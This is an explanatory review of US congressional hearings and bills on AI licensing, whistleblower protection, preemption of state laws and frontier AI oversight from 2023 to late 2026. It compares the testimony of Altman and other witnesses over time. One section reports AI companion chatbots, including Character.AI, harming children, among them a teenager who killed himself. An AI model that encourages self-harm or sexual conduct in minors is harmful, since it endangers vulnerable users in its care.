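Blumenthal also wanted the witnesses' views on the framework that he and Hawley had published in September 2023. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an unofficial copy in a database of AI policy, has five parts:

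- **Licensing and oversight.** Companies developing advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a license they would have to manage risks, test models before release, control their data and report incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules.
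- **Liability.** The oversight body and victims could both take companies to court, and Section 230 would not protect AI.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety. People would have a right to know when they are dealing with AI, and providers would have to mark deepfakes.
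- **Consumers and children.** People could ask for a human to review important decisions made by AI. Strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

The framework went further than Altman had in May 2023. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, though Altman had said licensing was for future systems. It also combined licensing with a right to sue, which Hawley had preferred to an agency.

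When Blumenthal presented the framework at the September 2023 hearing, Brad Smith of Microsoft supported both licenses and an independent agency. Dally accepted stricter licensing for high-risk uses "when necessary". Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but in September 2024 he told the insiders that the text of a bill would be ready "very, very shortly".

None of the four witnesses opposed the framework, but they did not all support the same parts. Harris endorsed licensing, liability and labels for AI-generated content. Saunders supported the oversight body and transparency rules but did not mention licensing. Toner wrote in praise of the senators' work, but the only licenses among the six measures she proposed were for auditors. Mitchell did not ask for licensing either.

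Kennedy was the only senator to press the witnesses on licensing, asking what good a license would do. Harris compared it to licenses for doctors and lawyers, who can lose the right to practice if they break their profession's code. He said a code for AI should forbid systems that harm people or discriminate against them. The comparison did not explain much, because the framework would license companies rather than individual professionals. Harris also did not say how an official could tell in advance that a model would never cause harm.

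### Disagreements over AGI and open models

Blumenthal ended by asking when AI would be as smart as people. Harris said the answer might not matter much for policy. He had attended conferences with researchers who worried about human extinction, and found that they wanted almost the same laws he wanted for dealing with bias and deepfakes.

Mitchell questioned the goal of building AI with human-level intelligence. She said she did not know what that would mean for an AI system, and suggested building models for specific tasks, which would be easier to test and control. Toner, by contrast, argued in writing that Congress did not need to settle the definition of AGI before preparing for it.

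The sharpest disagreement was over open models. Harris wanted no exemptions for them in any AI law, because developers can never recall them after release. He criticized Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer, for continuing to host versions of an image generator whose training data included child sexual abuse material. Mitchell said she had not known about this and would follow up. She added that a model can be partly open. For example, Hugging Face can require people to identify themselves or complete training before downloading one. Such requirements may limit who gets a model, but they don't address Harris's point about copies already in circulation.

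### Replies and criticism

Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but he doubted it would be ready in time. The day before the hearing, the company had announced that its safety and security committee would become an independent board committee with the power to delay releases.

Press coverage added little from the AI companies. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* includes no comment from OpenAI, Google or Meta. It also runs two of Toner's sentences together and leaves out her estimate of when insiders expect AGI.

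Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, criticized the whole series of six hearings. She argued that industry witnesses had led senators to believe that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that it serves American values. But she quoted none of the four insiders, and some of their testimony contradicts those beliefs. Toner disputed the usual argument about China, and Harris insisted that it was not too late to act. Leach also objected that talk of the future distracts from harms that AI is already causing. This objection applies to Saunders's testimony, but much less to Mitchell's and Harris's.

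### Whistleblower protection since the hearing

Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. Saunders said that when he resigned, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign would lose their equity. He did not mention that OpenAI had dropped this policy in May 2024, after Vox reported it. Altman said then that he was embarrassed and had not known about the policy, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

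Mitchell said a potential whistleblower is alone against a rich company's lawyers, and wanted an agency that employees could call for advice. In writing, she called existing protections "virtually meaningless" because companies can easily disguise retaliation.

Toner pointed out a gap in whistleblower laws, which mostly protect people who report illegal acts. Few laws covered AI safety, so a company could do something dangerous without breaking any. Saunders wanted protection for people who report risks to society as well as those who report crimes. He attached to his written testimony an open letter in which current and former AI company employees asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.

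Twelve days after the hearing, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that included whistleblower protections. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress. Its sponsors included Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, who had all questioned the insiders. The bill addressed the gap Toner had described by covering employees who report a serious danger to the public even if no law has been broken. The main federal bills to regulate frontier AI were still proposals in December 2026, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

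California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger of catastrophe to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The law gives employees some of what Saunders asked for, but it does not cover all staff or protect reports to outside safety organizations.

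That last limit may matter in a dispute that began in October 2026. OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

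The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that his job included talking to METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what OpenAI's rules allowed.

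## The May 2025 hearings and the case against licensing

Sam Altman testified to the Senate again on 8 May 2025, almost two years after asking senators to license the most powerful AI models. This time he appeared before the Commerce Committee, with Brad Smith of Microsoft, Lisa Su of AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave. The subject was how to beat China in AI, and much of the discussion was about electricity, building permits and chip exports. But the chairman, Ted Cruz, also wanted to show that requiring government approval for AI models would be a mistake, and none of the four witnesses disagreed.

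Cruz argued mainly from history. In the 1990s Congress regulated the internet lightly, while Europe chose heavier rules. He said the two economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger, almost entirely because of technology and shale. (At a House hearing 13 days later, Representative Brett Guthrie said the economies had been equal in 2008 and that the gap was about 75%.)

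Cruz also attacked California's SB 1047 as a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office that issues driver's licenses. He said the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated", but the legislature had passed it and Governor Newsom had vetoed it.

### What Altman said in 2023 and 2025

The table sets Altman's answers in Hendrix's transcript of the 2023 hearing beside those in Lima-Strong's transcript of the 2025 one.

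| Date | Question | Altman's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Graham: should these tools be licensed? | "Yeah. We've been calling for this." |
| 16 May 2023 | Kennedy: what reforms would you make? | "form a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" |
| 8 May 2025 | Cruz: how harmful would a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process" be? | "I think that would be disastrous." |
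| 8 May 2025 | Schatz: is self-regulation sufficient for now? | "No, I think some policy is good." |

A license is a kind of prior approval, so Altman seems to have rejected his own proposal. He could reply that Cruz asked only about a heavy-handed process like Europe's, and that he had wanted licenses only for models more powerful than those of 2023. But models had improved a great deal by 2025, and he told Senator John Fetterman that AI was bringing "a sort of new era of human history". By his own 2023 reasoning, the case for licensing should have become stronger, but no senator asked him about this.

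Cruz's comparison with Europe was also misleading. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, but not to get a government permit before release. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he didn't think anyone on his side was proposing European-style approval.

Altman explained "disastrous" by saying American companies would fall behind if rules limited their training data, stopped them from building data centers or kept them from making products people want. Little of this concerned safety reviews. He came closer to discussing them when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. Altman said OpenAI staff joke that each new product is "not available in the EU", because of a long process before release, and that European users can be months behind. Delay is a real drawback of prior approval, though he did not say which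 European rule caused it.

Lima-Strong's summary above the transcript makes Altman sound more extreme than he was. Lima-Strong writes that Altman called it disastrous to require developers to "vet their systems before rolling them out". Cruz had asked about government approval, which is different from a company testing its own model. The May 2023 page has no summary, so readers had to find the licensing proposal themselves.

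The 2025 transcript has two other errors that could mislead readers about who supports what. Senator Todd Young's questions appear under Cruz's name, so Cruz seems to argue for adopting American AI standards shortly after calling "standards" a code word for regulation. The transcript also has Smith mentioning an op-ed by Cruz and "Senator Graham", but the co-author was former senator Phil Gramm, not Lindsey Graham, who had pushed for licensing in 2023.

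### Why Altman changed his position

In his own explanation to Schatz, Altman said it was easy for policy to go too far and that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of that, but he did not say what he had learned.

Competition with China is the explanation that best fits the rest of Altman's testimony. He said American models were the best in the world, but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". But he had already warned in 2023 that regulation could help China catch up, and he supported licensing anyway. The main change since then was the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose app had briefly overtaken ChatGPT in downloads. When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, Altman said it was "not a huge deal".

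Politics had changed more than his view of China had. In 2023 Democrats held the White House and the Senate, and Graham, a Republican, was demanding an agency. By May 2025 President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, and Republicans ran the Senate. In his opening speech, Cruz said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported paternalistic regulation. Altman then said Cruz had inspired him to put aside his prepared remarks, and told a story about growing up with the American internet.

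OpenAI also had more to lose from delays. ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, and the company was building data centers under Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project. But commercial interest alone is an unsatisfying explanation, because it could also explain support for licensing, which might have protected OpenAI from smaller rivals.

Smith had supported licenses and an independent agency in September 2023, but in May 2025 he warned against "pre-approval requirements", including at state level. The fact that he and Altman both moved in this direction suggests that politics and competition mattered more than anything Altman had learned personally. At the end of the hearing, however, Smith said it would help the industry if the federal government took the lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

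### What Altman still supported

Altman accepted some regulation. He told Senator Tim Sheehy that "of course" there would be rules and guardrails. When Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether regulation should depend on risk, he said the idea made a lot of sense to him. She was promoting a bill on the riskiest uses of AI, an approach close to IBM's in 2023.

He also supported tighter protections for children, penalties for harmful deepfakes and some limits on chip exports. He told Senator Jerry Moran that privacy would become one of the most important issues in AI, because people share so much with chatbots.

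Altman had moved from supporting compulsory safety testing to supporting voluntary testing. In 2023 he wanted the law to require independent audits. In 2025 Senator John Hickenlooper asked him about voluntary evaluations by qualified outsiders, and he called outside testers "a critical part" of OpenAI's process. Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes, but Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted the industry to work out the standards first.

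Altman was clearer about state laws, saying it would be "quite bad" to have 50 different sets of rules and asking for "one federal framework that is light touch". But when Cruz proposed a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, Altman said he was not sure what that meant. He repeated that he wanted a single federal approach, but did not quite endorse the ten-year period.

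### The ten-year moratorium on state laws

The week after Altman testified, the Republican-led House Energy and Commerce Committee added a provision to a large budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI and automated decision-making for ten years. States could still have enforced general laws that didn't single out AI, such as those against fraud. The moratorium would therefore have blocked any state licensing scheme for AI, along with much milder rules.

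On 21 May one of the committee's subcommittees heard from four witnesses. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce supported the moratorium. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, opposed it. Marc Bhargava of General Catalyst, an investor in Anthropic and many smaller AI companies, wanted national rules in place of state ones, and thought some disclosures about models should be compulsory if they were simple. Representative Jay Obernolte counted him as a supporter of the moratorium "with some caveats", although Bhargava's opening statement did not mention it.

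Supporters of the moratorium said state legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills since January, with different definitions and requirements. Bhargava, who had once run a financial technology startup that operated across several states, said it struggled against larger rivals with more lawyers. Kak replied that about half of the state proposals concerned deepfakes, and that many others required companies only to disclose when they used AI. A count of bills also exaggerates the burden on small companies, since most bills never become law. But Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, who had signed a broad AI law, now supported the moratorium.

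Thierer said consumer protection and civil rights laws already cover harm caused by AI. Obernolte told critics to "read the freaking bill", because it kept those laws in force. Kak described AI systems that had cut home care for 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment fraud. She argued that lawsuits are slow and expensive, and that some harms can't be undone. Her argument was stronger on this point, because general laws mostly help people after something has gone wrong, while laws like Colorado's make companies look for problems beforehand.

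Members disagreed about whether a moratorium on state AI laws would make Congress act. Obernolte said nobody wanted it to last ten years, and that he would love it to be "months, not years". He thought states with their own privacy laws were now blocking a national one, and that the same could happen with AI. Representative Lori Trahan thought a moratorium would make Congress even less likely to act, since companies would already have what they wanted. Representative Kim Schrier wanted national protections in place before deciding what to do about state laws.

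Thierer's main precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily banned certain taxes on the internet. Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016, which is not reassuring for people who feared a long moratorium. The tax ban was also much narrower than a ban on AI laws.

Europe came up again as a warning against requiring approval before release. Bhargava said some of his firm's European companies had sent documents for audits of three models and waited more than a year without really hearing back. He also criticized a rule that data must be "free of errors", but left out that the AI Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". Trahan argued that America's success owed more to immigration, research funding and lenient bankruptcy laws. Bhargava agreed those mattered, but thought regulation was partly why Europe was behind.

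Hendrix's transcript opens with a table of quotations, and at least two of the attributions don't match the transcript itself. He credits Representative Yvette Clarke with a passage that Schrier speaks in the transcript. He quotes Representative Russ Fulcher, a Republican, as saying that "a patchwork of various state laws is not good for innovation", but in the transcript Trahan says those words while arguing against the moratorium.

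The House passed the budget bill the next morning with the moratorium in it. Senators first rewrote the provision to tie it to federal broadband money, but on 1 July 2025 they voted 99–1 to remove it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the effort. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Chatbots and children

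The most important of the later 2025 hearings was Senator Hawley's on 16 September, about chatbots that harm children. Lima-Strong published the transcript the next day, and the official print is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Three parents testified, along with experts from Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. One parent, Megan Garcia, had lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot. Kak had described his case in May. Another mother, using the name Jane Doe, said Character.AI was marketed as "fun and safe" for children of 12 and over, as Senator Hawley's office reported in *ICYMI* (2025). The Judiciary Committee later approved Hawley and Blumenthal's GUARD Act. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, the bill would ban AI companions for minors, require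 companions to disclose that they aren't human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots push children toward suicide or sexual conduct.

### Licensing in December 2026

After the moratorium failed, Obernolte and Trahan began working together. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their first draft in June. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July the two backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Its sponsors wanted national standards so that rules would not vary by state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

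Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same week, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government safety standards, compulsory independent audits and no ban on stronger state laws, but did not ask for licensing.

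No frontier AI bill has become federal law, but three serious proposals are before Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest toward licensing by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable political shift.

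The Trump administration has been controlling some releases without a licensing law. In a June 2026 executive order, it asked companies to give the government early access to their top models, and said this was not a licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes this as licensing in practice.

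Hashim and colleagues likewise wrote that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. They reported that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.
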